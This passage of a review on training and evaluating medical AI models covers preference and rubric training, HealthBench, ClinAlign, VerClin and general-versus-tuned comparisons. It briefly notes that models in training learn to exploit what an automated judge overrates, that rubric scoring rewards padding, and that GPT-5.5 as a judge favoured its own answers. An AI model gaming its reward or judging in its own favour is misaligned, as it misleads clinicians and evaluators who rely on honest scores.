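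At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with *β* at 0.1. A tenfold change in each direction would bring it to 0.49.

Only the difference between the two logarithms matters, so training can lower the loss while making both answers less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls faster. A pair also doesn't record why one answer was preferred. If physicians preferred an answer because it told the patient to go to hospital, but it was also longer, the model may learn to write longer answers.

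### Scoring answers against a rubric

A rubric supplies the reasons as a list of weighted criteria, usually written by clinicians, and a judge decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the points earned, minus any deductions, divided by the maximum possible. The table applies an invented rubric to the case of the sixty-year-old man with pneumonia, whose doctor asked, "Is there pneumonia?"

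| Criterion | Points | Grounded answer | "Yes, there is pneumonia." | Thorough answer with an invented finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locates the opacity in the right lower lung | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives infection as the likely cause | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Says that one view cannot exclude a tumour | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Advises a repeat X-ray if the opacity persists | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Reports a finding that is not on the film | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
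| **Total out of 15** | | **15 (100%)** | **4 (27%)** | **9 (60%)** |

To train on such scores, developers have the model write several answers to each question. A judge, nearly always another language model, scores each answer. Training then makes answers that score above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

With all three answers in the group, the average is 62%, so training reinforces only the grounded one. But early in training, the model may not yet have produced the grounded answer. Without it, the average is 43%, and training would push the model towards the answer with the invented finding unless the penalty exceeded 11 points. The clinicians who set the weights therefore decide how much thoroughness can compensate for a false statement.

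### HealthBench

The standard rubric test is OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 text conversations about health, some with members of the public and some with clinicians. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, using a separate rubric for each conversation. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two further versions. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Professional, from 2026, has 525 tasks from clinicians' chats and adjusts scores for answer length.

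Fan and colleagues measured GPT-4.1 at 13.5% on Hard and 27.0% on Professional. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scored 40.4% and 46.9%. Lyu and colleagues used the same judge and measured GPT-4.1 at 16.0% on Hard. That is 2.5 points above Fan's figure, so a lead of a point or two on Hard deserves little weight.

OpenAI still reports HealthBench for its newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has a section on it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, adds a section on a separate test, MentalHealthBench. Southern's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the free default model, performed comparably to its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations. OpenAI created HealthBench and also develops many of the models evaluated on it, which is a reason to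 use other tests as well.

### ClinAlign

ClinAlign is the fullest attempt so far to turn physicians' judgements into training data. Lyu and colleagues took 103,575 questions from public collections in which users had compared two models' answers, and used GPT-5.1 to select the 7,034 medical ones. Three physicians then chose the better answer in each pair, without relying on the users' choices. Their choices matched the users' only 60% to 64% of the time, so ordinary user ratings would have been a poor substitute.

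GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on the two answers and the physicians' majority choice. One physician corrected the draft and a second checked the corrections. If either rejected the rubric, it went through another round. About three-quarters passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds. The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or a little over five minutes and about two dollars per example.

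To cover more questions, Lyu and colleagues grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 principles. The principles depend on how urgent a question is, how uncertain the situation is, whether the user is a professional, and what kind of task the question involves. For example, when only an examination or test could settle a serious question, the principle is to state the limits, avoid a definitive diagnosis and name a low-risk way to find out. GPT-5.1 then used the principles to write rubrics for 16,872 more questions, with no physician involved.

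Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on several versions of the rubrics. The last two columns come from LLMEval-Med, a separate text-only test.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2% | 40.6% | 39.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% | 39.2% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' revisions | 22.9% | 51.0% | 46.1% | 81.7% |
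| Rubrics from principles, same questions | 24.4% | 51.1% | 42.2% | 80.7% |
| Rubrics from principles, more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% | 44.7% | 87.2% |

Most of the gain on HealthBench Hard came before physicians had edited any criteria. Their editing added 1.7 points on Hard and 4.1 on the full test, and the safety score fell by 3.6. These figures understate what the physicians contributed, because GPT-5.1 had already been given their preferred answers when it wrote the drafts. But they suggest that the physicians' choices between answers, together with a capable model's own standards for a good reply, did more than the slower work of revising rubrics. The differences on LLMEval-Med are also small in absolute terms. Fan and colleagues count 102 reasoning questions and 109 safety questions in that test, so editing changed the results by seven reasoning questions and four safety questions.

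The larger Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, rose from 15.0% to 33.4% on HealthBench Hard after training on the full set. That put it slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 (31.6%) and slightly behind Baichuan-M2 (34.7%), a medical model of similar size. The starting and trained models differ only in this training, so the 18-point gain is good evidence that rubric training improves the conduct HealthBench measures. The reasoning score rose by five points, but Lyu and colleagues say such gains were not consistently significant. They conclude that the method mainly makes answers more helpful and safer, which fits the view that it teaches conduct rather than medicine.

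Imitation worked less well here too. In a pilot, Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the rubrics for 3,000 HealthBench questions, had it write 9,000 answers, and trained Qwen3-4B to reproduce them. Qwen3-4B's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on questions outside the training set showed no lasting improvement.

The principles can also help a model that has had no extra training. A tool classifies the question, retrieves the relevant principles and turns them into a rubric, which the model then revises its draft to meet. This raised scores on HealthBench Hard for every model that Lyu and colleagues tried, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds of revision.

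### Correcting answers from outside the model

Med-Aligner takes revision further by using a second model to do it. Meng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios*, trained a module of 2 billion parameters on 267,524 anonymised medical records with preferred and non-preferred responses. The module learns how the two kinds of response differ, then revises another model's answers to be more like the preferred ones. Because the main model's weights don't change, a hospital could add the module to a commercial model that it cannot retrain, and could remove the module if it caused harm.

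Meng and colleagues attached the module to eight text models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. Helpfulness rose by an average of 27% to 41% on three medical datasets, and harmlessness by 11% and 17% on two sets of harmful requests. Honesty improved by a median of only 1.7%. The scores came from other models trained on experts' preferences, so part of the gains may come from traits that such models score highly. Meng and colleagues list the lack of clinical trials as a limitation, and all eight models are now old. Med-Aligner also works only on text, so it could add a missing warning to a radiology answer but couldn't check the image for the lesion that the answer describes.

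Fan and colleagues replace part of the judgement with logic. Their system, VerClin, converts each guideline into conditions that trigger it, conditions that exclude it and a priority from low to critical. It also breaks the patient's case into separate claims. A program then marks each condition as supported, contradicted, both or unknown. An exclusion supported by the evidence overrides any trigger. Missing information counts as unknown, not as a "no".

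In one example, a 52-year-old man has had chest tightness on exertion for four days. His first troponin test, which detects heart damage, is normal. He also has a sore calf after a 13-hour flight. A model that reasons from the most likely explanation might send him home. In VerClin, the normal troponin does not contradict the evidence for a clot in the lung, so the guideline on clots still applies.

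VerClin ranks guidelines by adding a number for priority, from 0 (critical) to 3 (low), to a number for trigger strength, from 0 (strong) to 2 (weak), and puts the lowest totals first. A critical guideline with a weak trigger scores 2, so it ranks above a low-priority one with a strong trigger, which scores 3. This puts the most harmful possible errors near the top, as the sixth behaviour on the list of grounded conduct requires. Language models then judge whether each guideline suits the case, and GPT-5.2 writes the answer. Nothing checks that the answer follows the guidelines, so the formal part of VerClin doesn't cover the text that the patient or doctor reads.

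VerClin scored 50.4% on HealthBench Hard and 74.4% on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.2 reached 45.7% and 69.9% when Fan and colleagues gave it the five most relevant guidelines as text, so most of the gain came from access to the guidelines and a smaller part from the logic. Fan and colleagues drew the guidelines from rubrics and guidance supplied with the benchmarks, refined the system using its failures on the same tests, and describe the results as fitted to the benchmark. It is not known how VerClin would perform with a hospital's own guidelines.

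Formal knowledge can also replace the human judge in preference training. In *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026) had a text model with 7 billion parameters write eight answers to each question. A program scored each answer against a network of 847,392 medical entities, such as drugs, diseases and findings. The score is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: whether the advice keeps the body within safe limits, how plausible its medical links are, and one minus the severity of its worst drug interaction. Because the numbers are multiplied, a single serious danger makes the whole score low. An answer with 0.9 on the first two and an interaction of severity 0.95 scores 0.04.

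Abdullah and colleagues trained the model on the resulting pairs with ORPO, a method related to DPO that does not need a frozen copy of the model. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each answer found physiologically impossible statements in 5.1% of this model's answers, compared with 14.1% for a model trained with ORPO on 5,000 human preferences. The scenarios were synthetic, so the result may not hold for real patients, but it suggests that clinicians' preferences are a weak source for facts that a database can check. However, such a network could not be used to determine when a doctor ought to ask another question.

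### From text to scans

In a medical multimodal model, the *x* in the DPO loss includes the image, but training does not guarantee that the model uses it. If the preferred answers are better written than the rejected ones, the model can learn the difference from the words alone. Developers can prevent this by making the two answers identical except for one finding. For the man with pneumonia, the preferred answer would report an opacity in the right lower lung, and the rejected answer would put it in the left lung or add fluid that isn't there.

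Another kind of pair keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. The loss compares the probability of "opacity in the right lower lung" given the man's film with its probability given a healthy person's film. A model that ignores the image gives the answer the same probability in both cases, so it can lower the loss only by using the image. This directly trains the first grounded behaviour, in which the answer changes when the scan does.

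Rubric rewards also work for radiology reports if the criteria are findings. Suppose the radiologist's report lists an opacity in the right lower lung, no fluid and a normal heart, and the model's report agrees except that it describes fluid. Two of the model's three statements are correct, and they match two of the radiologist's three findings, for an F1 score of 0.67. A reward based on shared wording would fall only slightly, since "no fluid" and "fluid" differ by one word. Developers can also weight the findings, so that missing a collapsed lung lowers the reward more than missing an old rib fracture. The reward is only as reliable as the program that extracts the findings, and it penalises a model for reporting a real finding that the radiologist left out.

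MedMO's last training stage used a reward of this kind for locations, and it recovered some of the accuracy that earlier stages had lost in locating findings on chest X-rays. A program computed the reward from boxes already in the data, so the result shows the value of checking findings but provides little evidence about clinicians' judgements of whole answers. ClinAlign did not require its physicians or automated judge to look at scans.

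### Clinicians disagree with one another

Training on clinicians' judgements assumes that they largely agree. ClinAlign's three physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47.

Seegmiller and colleagues found even less agreement on exact content. They estimated how much editing a draft would save a clinician by comparing it with the reply the clinician had written. The best models' drafts would save 25% to 26%, and another clinician's reply to the same message would save 24%. By this measure, the models already matched a colleague, and the remaining gap reflects differences between individuals more than any lack of skill. However, a single reply is a harsh standard, because a different draft may be just as good.

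Lyu and colleagues settle disagreements by majority vote, which gives a two-to-one split the same weight as a unanimous choice. Developers could instead train less strongly on pairs that divide physicians. Asking clinicians about general themes rather than exact content also helps. In the message study, agreement between clinicians rose from 0.24 for content to 0.62 for themes, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some themes still divided them, such as whether to include a backup plan, where agreement was only 0.06. Some clinicians said that such plans burden patients more than they help. A majority vote would impose one habit on everyone here, so Seegmiller and colleagues recommend adapting models to individual clinicians. That makes sense for tone and backup plans, but it would be a mistake for questions such as whether chest pain needs an ambulance, where a clinician's unusual preference may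 be wrong.

### Automated judges

Clinicians write the criteria, but language models do nearly all the scoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as judges. Where studies reported agreement with experts, the median was 83%. The median kappa was 0.78, and the median correlation between judges' and experts' scores was 0.69.

These figures are respectable, but they depend heavily on the task and on how agreement is measured. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In another, raw agreement of 80% corresponded to a kappa of 0.59, because one rating was so common that about 50% agreement would be expected by chance. Judges did best with narrow questions and explicit rubrics, and worst with open-ended counselling. For images, the review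 reports a kappa of 0.88 for GPT-4o, but the model was assessing image quality, which is easier than confirming that a lesion is present.

A judge's errors matter more when it is used to train a model than when it is used to test one. Random errors tend to cancel out in a test, but a model in training learns to write whatever the judge overrates. According to the review by Li and colleagues, judges can mistake fluent writing for accuracy and an assertive tone for expertise, and can miss errors that models from their own family also make. ClinAlign is exposed to this last risk, since a Qwen model scored the answers of the Qwen models in training. That judge matched GPT-4.1's verdicts on 87.6% of criteria, but agreement between two automated judges does not show how often a physician would agree with either. Using GPT-4.1 for the final test gives some protection, because tricks that work on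 one judge may fail on another.

### Coverage and judgement

A rubric gives points for what an answer includes, so the easiest way to score well is to include a lot. VerClin's results fit this pattern. Its largest gain over GPT-5.2 given the guidelines as text was in completeness, and it scored lower only on following instructions. Fan and colleagues suggest that its answers may have become less direct as they covered more.

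Busy clinicians may want short drafts. In the message study, clinicians' own replies averaged between 53 and 70 words, and only a third of them gave an assessment. A rubric with points for an assessment, a plan and a backup plan would give higher scores to long drafts, which a clinician would then have to cut.

Developers can reduce the problem by penalising unneeded or unsupported statements, or by adjusting for length as HealthBench Professional does, which narrowed VerClin's lead without removing it. They can also keep some comparisons of whole answers, since a physician who prefers the shorter of two replies has already weighed what it leaves out. These methods don't show whether a model needs retraining to behave well. When Seegmiller and colleagues described the eight themes in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored 0.26 on their editing measure, compared with 0.25 for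 their best preference-trained model.

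## The case for general models without medical tuning

In the study of patients' messages, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched a model trained for the task when its prompt described good replies. Some researchers expect this to be the usual outcome. They think a hospital should use the strongest general model it can get, without fine-tuning it, and give it clear instructions, medical sources and a fixed procedure for reaching a decision.

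The main argument is scale. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says that once general models are large enough to take in specialist data, they often outperform smaller bespoke ones. "General" here means that a model has not been tuned into a separate medical version, though its training data includes plenty of medical textbooks and journal articles.

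General models are also faster to update. A hospital that relies on prompts can switch to a better model when one comes out, whereas a new model has to be tuned before it can replace a medical one. Finally, medical tuning may weaken the developer's safety training. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot weaken that training, but instructions and retrieved text can still change how a model behaves.

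### Medprompt

The best-known early result for this view dates from November 2023 and involves only text. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model tuned on medical questions, had scored 86.5% on the MedQA exam questions. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tried to beat it with GPT-4 and better prompting. Their method, Medprompt, works like this:

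1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. The program keeps the reasoning only when the answer is right.
2. For each new question, the program finds the five stored questions closest in meaning and puts them in the prompt, along with their reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time. The most frequent answer wins.

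GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five ordinary examples in the prompt and 90.2% with Medprompt. Without Medprompt's other steps, it scored higher with reasoning it wrote itself (86.9%) than with reasoning written by clinical experts (83.8%). Medprompt needed five model calls per question, while Med-PaLM 2 used up to 44. Nori and colleagues held out a fifth of each dataset until the end, and GPT-4 did as well on those questions as on the rest, so they had probably not just fitted the prompts to the test questions.

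However, GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 are different models, so the result can't show what tuning would have added to GPT-4. Medprompt needs a stock of medical questions with known answers, and its last step shuffles multiple-choice options, which a doctor's question doesn't have. Nori and colleagues warned that exam scores may not carry over to practice, and they thought fine-tuning was worth pursuing alongside prompting.

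### Two studies of clinical tools, two winners

More recent comparisons test commercial products. OpenEvidence, which Spichak describes as a language model trained on medical literature, answers doctors' questions and gives references. The company estimates that 40% of physicians use it.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models did better than specialised clinical tools. The final version, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Spichak, it used 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, and three AI models assessed the answers.

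In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer of the first version saw "fundamental flaws" in the design. Reviewers also pointed out that the general models' training data might have included the benchmark answers. Vishwanath and colleagues then added 100 questions based on real physicians' queries. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the general models again scored highest.

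OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It alleged that the researchers had a conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, a co-author, stood by the study and said the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests.

Within weeks, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. In that study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties, again without knowing the source. The table gives the share of comparisons each system won on accuracy minus the share it lost.

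| System | Wins minus losses on accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

Each study took its real questions from users of a product on the side that performed better. Vishwanath and colleagues used questions that staff had put to an institution's ChatGPT service, and Feng and colleagues used questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. Doctors may well ask the two tools different things. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy on HealthBench, a more neutral test, but by a smaller margin of 14 points.

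Feng's study has the better judges because it used many more physicians and matched them to their specialties, while the earlier study's twelve came from a single institution. Feng and colleagues also had AI models judge the same pairs, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers although the physicians had ranked them last. That casts doubt on the part of the earlier study that AI models judged. However, OpenEvidence ran Feng's survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. Answer length may also have affected the ratings, since GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

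Neither study isolates the effect of medical training. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for its users, and they gave the general models web search but few clinical instructions. A hospital could add references, a clinical layout and better instructions to an untuned model, so OpenEvidence's win does not refute the case against tuning.

### Comparisons on images

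General models far outperformed medically tuned ones in the largest comparison on images. *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested 51 models on 1,534 questions with images, taken from Korean medical licensing exams. Each question has five options, and always choosing the option that is most often correct scores 22.4%.

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | General, hosted by Google | 96.9% |
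| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | General, open | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | General, open | 76.5% |
| Lingshu-32B | Medical, open | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General, open | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct | General, open, older | 63.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Medical, open | 44.4% |

These figures support the argument about updating. Lingshu-32B, the best of the medical models, beat its base model, Qwen2.5-VL, by three points, but the next generation of Qwen beat Qwen2.5-VL by more than thirteen without medical tuning. A developer who spends a year tuning an old model may end up with one that performs worse than a new model anyone can download.

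*LiveClin* (2026), by contrast, concludes that general upgrades no longer bring automatic gains and that developers need to optimise models for medicine. On its clinical cases, chosen to avoid questions that could have been in the models' training data, o3 and GPT-5 scored slightly higher than attending physicians but lower than chief physicians. The Korean exams date from 2012 to 2023, so they may have been in some models' training data.

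The Korean scores are also weak evidence of how well a model reads a scan, because a question's text can suggest an answer without the image. In one sample question, a 67-year-old man has a sudden, splitting headache, a stiff neck and vomiting. Most doctors would suspect bleeding around the brain, which is one of the options, before looking at the CT.

*Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (Xue, Quadri and colleagues, 2026) avoided leaked questions by using new photographs of 20 patients' wounds. Each model answered twelve questions about each wound, such as whether it was infected and which dressing to use. ChatGPT answered 72.5% correctly and Claude 62.1%. HuluMed, the best medical model, answered 40.0% correctly, and MedGemma 27B 17.5%.

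The scoring explains part of the gap. Xue and colleagues marked any hedged answer wrong, even if it pointed to the right treatment. They say Claude lost many marks this way, and that MedGemma 27B often failed to give a direct answer at all. Five of the questions were yes or no and two had three options, so guessing on those seven alone would score about 26%. MedGemma 27B's score therefore partly reflects its failure to follow the format. Marking every hedged answer wrong is also a poor rule for clinical use, where a model ought to admit when a photograph can't settle a question.

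*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compared general and medical models of the same size, so size can't explain its results, though it could explain the wins of ChatGPT and Claude. LLaVA-1.5 beat LLaVA-Med at 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL beat MedGemma at 4 billion, on all five types of image. The benchmark tests how well models avoid making things up, and the paper suggests that tuning can add medical knowledge while weakening this ability. But Qwen3-VL and MedGemma come from different model families, so the difference between them may have little to do with medical tuning.

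### HIV care: a warning about unequal models

In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) tested seven general and three medical models on 63 open-ended, text-only questions, some about basic facts and others about complicated patients. To test for cognitive bias, they repeated 21 of the patient cases with a misleading remark added, such as that the doctor had recently diagnosed lung cancer in someone with similar symptoms. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 5 against expert-checked reference answers.

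| Model | Type | Comprehension | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 4.12 | 4.03 | 4.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 4.08 | 3.98 | 4.43 |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 3.96 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 3.89 | 3.68 | 4.21 |
| Meditron 3 70B | Medical | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.90 |
| Med42 v2 70B | Medical | 3.61 | 3.45 | 3.90 |

The two leading models are general, but MedGemma came close behind them and beat Llama, a general model more than twice its size. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues warn that the results can't be taken as evidence that medical tuning is ineffective, because the models also differ in generation, scale of training and overall capability. They recommend comparing models within a family, such as Gemma with MedGemma. Yet in their recommendations they also call current methods of medical tuning insufficient, which is a stronger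 claim than their comparison can support.

The automated scores also need some caution. Four clinicians checked nine of the answers, and GPT-4o ranked those answers in roughly the same order as the clinicians but rated their safety 1.2 points higher than they did on average.

### Adding sources and a fixed procedure

The case for untuned models relies on retrieved sources, which the HIV study also tested. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues gave two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma 27B, excerpts from American, European and WHO guidelines. Scores for comprehension, reasoning and knowledge fell slightly. Often the excerpts did not contain the answer, and sometimes a model discussed the excerpts instead of the question. On the questions that the guidelines covered, the excerpts helped Llama with the harder ones but still hurt it on the easy ones. In the VerClin tests, guidelines chosen to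 suit each case helped GPT-5.2, so the benefit seems to depend on finding the right passage.

Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models*, propose to make a model more reliable by changing its decision procedure and not its weights. They argue that models reach unsupported conclusions because nothing makes them check one kind of evidence against another. Their procedure for chest X-rays uses a small general model, Qwen2-VL, and has four steps:

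1. Programs collect extra evidence. They measure the brightness and texture of the film, summarise which regions influenced a separate image classifier, and pick out medical terms from the radiologist's report.
2. They write this evidence on a "feature card" in plain text and add it to the prompt, with the film and the report.
3. The model answers either in one go or in stages. In the staged version it first sees the film and report, then the image measurements, then the whole card.
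4. The answer has to give an impression, the evidence for it, an uncertainty between 0 and 1, its limitations and a safety note. The instructions forbid a definitive diagnosis.

Khan and colleagues report that hallucinated keywords fell from 1.14 per case with the film alone to 0.25 when the model also had the radiologist's report. Adding the rest of the card raised the figure slightly, to 0.28. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the model what a radiologist had already written, which doesn't help when the film has yet to be read. The image measurements and the classifier's summary, without the report, cut the figure to 0.60, which is a more useful result.

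The reported AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, also rose from 0.918 to 0.925. That figure comes from a separate statistical model, not from Qwen2-VL's answers. Text from the report alone scored 0.918, while the two kinds of image evidence scored 0.555 and 0.519, where 0.5 is chance.

In the staged version, tested on 50 cases, the share of answers that included limitations and a safety note fell from 100% to 80% after the model saw the full card. The model also initially gave every case the same uncertainty, 0.70, so a doctor could not use that figure to decide which answers to doubt. Khan and colleagues say that the procedure enforces agreement between sources, but their algorithm has no step that compares the sources. Requiring agreement is still sensible, and a fairer test would withhold the report and check whether the model defers when the evidence conflicts.

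*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which systems of clinical agents were only modestly more accurate than plain models but used more than ten times as many tokens in some settings.

### Replies from those who tune

MedGemma's developers accept that large general models often score higher. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) recommend MedGemma for users who need to run a model locally or offline, keep costs down, control how it is adapted, or freeze it so that its documented behaviour doesn't change. A hospital that isn't allowed to send scans to an outside company can't use Gemini 3.0 Pro through Google's servers, however well it does on exams. Sellergren and colleagues put the computing cost of the most expensive model they tested at 500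 times that of MedGemma 4B.

These are good reasons to use a small open model, but not necessarily a medical one. Hospitals can also run Qwen3-VL-4B on their own computers, and its reasoning version beat MedGemma 1.5 4B by more than 21 points on the Korean exams. *OpenMedLM* had already reported that prompting open general models can outperform fine-tuning on text-only medical questions.

Hosted medical tools can change without notice, just as hosted general models can. Feng and colleagues could identify the OpenEvidence system they tested only by its date, because it had no version number. If a hospital tests a hosted model in March and the provider replaces it in April, the hospital has not tested the model its doctors are using. Open models avoid this problem, whether they are general or medical.

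The strongest reply concerns images that are scarce in general training data. Sellergren and colleagues compared MedGemma with Gemini 2.5 Pro on three such types:

| Images | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 69.8% | 71.6% | 42.7% |
| Retina | 64.9% | 75.3% | 27.7% |
| Skin | 71.8% | 71.7% | 81.0% |

MedGemma had trained on other images from the same collections, which gave it an advantage. But it also led by about 11 points on two sets of chest X-rays from sources it had not trained on. General models are catching up on some of these images. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 63.4% at grading diabetic eye disease, far above the 27.7% in the table but still behind MedGemma 1.5.

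Local tuning can also help on a single narrow task. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could judge how well medical images line up with each other. Locally tuned models matched or beat the best general ones on the task they were tuned for but generalised less well to others. Similarly, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that general models were less accurate than task-specific ones on a text task, matching terms to standard medical vocabularies.

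In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model tuned mostly on SLAKE scored 83.0% on SLAKE's open questions, while GPT-5.5 scored 47.6%. On closed questions, where the form of the answer matters less, both scored about 80%. Much of the tuned model's lead probably came from learning the wording of SLAKE's answers, since tuning made it worse at the open questions in VQA-RAD.

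## Does medical tuning improve diagnosis and the use of the image?

Comparing a medical model with an unrelated general model doesn't isolate the effect of medical tuning, because the two also differ in age, size and original training. On the Korean exams, Lingshu-32B scored lower than a newer Qwen model but higher than the older one it started from, and only the second result is evidence about the effect of tuning.

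Comparing a medical model with the model it was tuned from can still mislead if the prompt suits one model better, or if the tuned model has only learned how a benchmark words its answers. A higher score also doesn't show whether the model based its answers on the scan.

### An early test of twelve pairs

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten text-only medical models and two medical multimodal models with the models they were built from. For the multimodal models, it compared LLaVA-Med with LLaVA and Med-Flamingo with Open-Flamingo on eight sets of image questions.

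For each model, Jeong and colleagues tried up to 11 prompt layouts and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of questions. To account for chance, they redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times and counted a win only if the medical model stayed ahead in nearly all of the redraws.

Testing two pairs of models on eight question sets gave 16 comparisons. Without sample questions in the prompt, the medical model won one, lost three and tied 12. Jeong and colleagues then repeated the analysis more loosely, giving both models the prompt that suited the medical one and counting any lead in accuracy as a win. The same medical models won ten of the 16. Small details of a prompt can matter this much. For one text-only pair, the best prompt layouts differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

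A tie here is weak evidence that two models are equally good. Five of the eight image sets had only 25 test questions each, so a real gain of ten points could easily have counted as a tie. But the medical multimodal models also showed no consistent advantage after Jeong and colleagues trained both models in each pair on the benchmarks' own training questions. The text-only medical models gained an average of 1.6 points on medical knowledge questions from this training, but did not gain consistently on questions about clinical notes.

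LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo date from 2023, and developers have since used far more medical data. The study remains useful for its method, which shows how easily developers can find an improvement where none exists.

### Four diagnoses, from easy to hard

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA with LLaVA-Med and Gemma 3 with MedGemma on four yes-or-no diagnoses, ranked by how many visual signs a doctor would have to weigh. The easiest is a brain tumour on an MRI scan, which is often a single bright mass. Pneumonia on a chest X-ray is harder, then skin cancer in close-up photographs, and the hardest is invasive breast cancer in tissue slides.

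Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without. McLaughlin and colleagues asked about each image in six ways, each with and without the instruction "Answer in one word". Across four models and four tasks, this produced 19,200 responses. GPT-5.1 classified each as correct, incorrect or refused.

The table gives the average F1 score for one-word answers, with refusals counted as errors. The figure in brackets is the approximate share of answers that were correct, excluding refusals.

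| Task | Gemma | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 70 (63%) | 83 (79%) | 66 (69%) | 25 (58%) |
| Pneumonia | 54 (59%) | 59 (70%) | 35 (56%) | 44 (50%) |
| Skin cancer | 42 (50%) | 60 (58%) | 36 (50%) | 38 (49%) |
| Breast cancer | 51 (52%) | 38 (51%) | 13 (51%) | 23 (51%) |

F1 is a poor guide on the harder tasks. A model that answered "yes" to all 100 images would find every case and be right half the time, for an F1 of 67, which is higher than every score below the first row. Gemma also lost points by refusing 21% to 37% of the questions on the harder tasks, whereas MedGemma almost always answered.

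The shares in brackets are easier to interpret, since guessing gives 50%. MedGemma was clearly better than Gemma at brain tumours and pneumonia and somewhat better at skin cancer. Neither did better than guessing on breast tissue, even though MedGemma had been trained on many tissue slides. LLaVA-Med was worse than LLaVA at brain tumours and pneumonia and no better at the rest. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that medical tuning gives no consistent benefit, which is true of the two pairs together but understates MedGemma's results.

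### The effect of wording

McLaughlin and colleagues found that small changes to a question could matter as much as the choice of model. MedGemma classified 56% of the chest X-rays correctly when the options were "A) Pneumonia, B) No pneumonia", and 75% when "No pneumonia" came first. The reported scores imply that it found about 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases with the first order and 25 with the second, with no false alarms either way.

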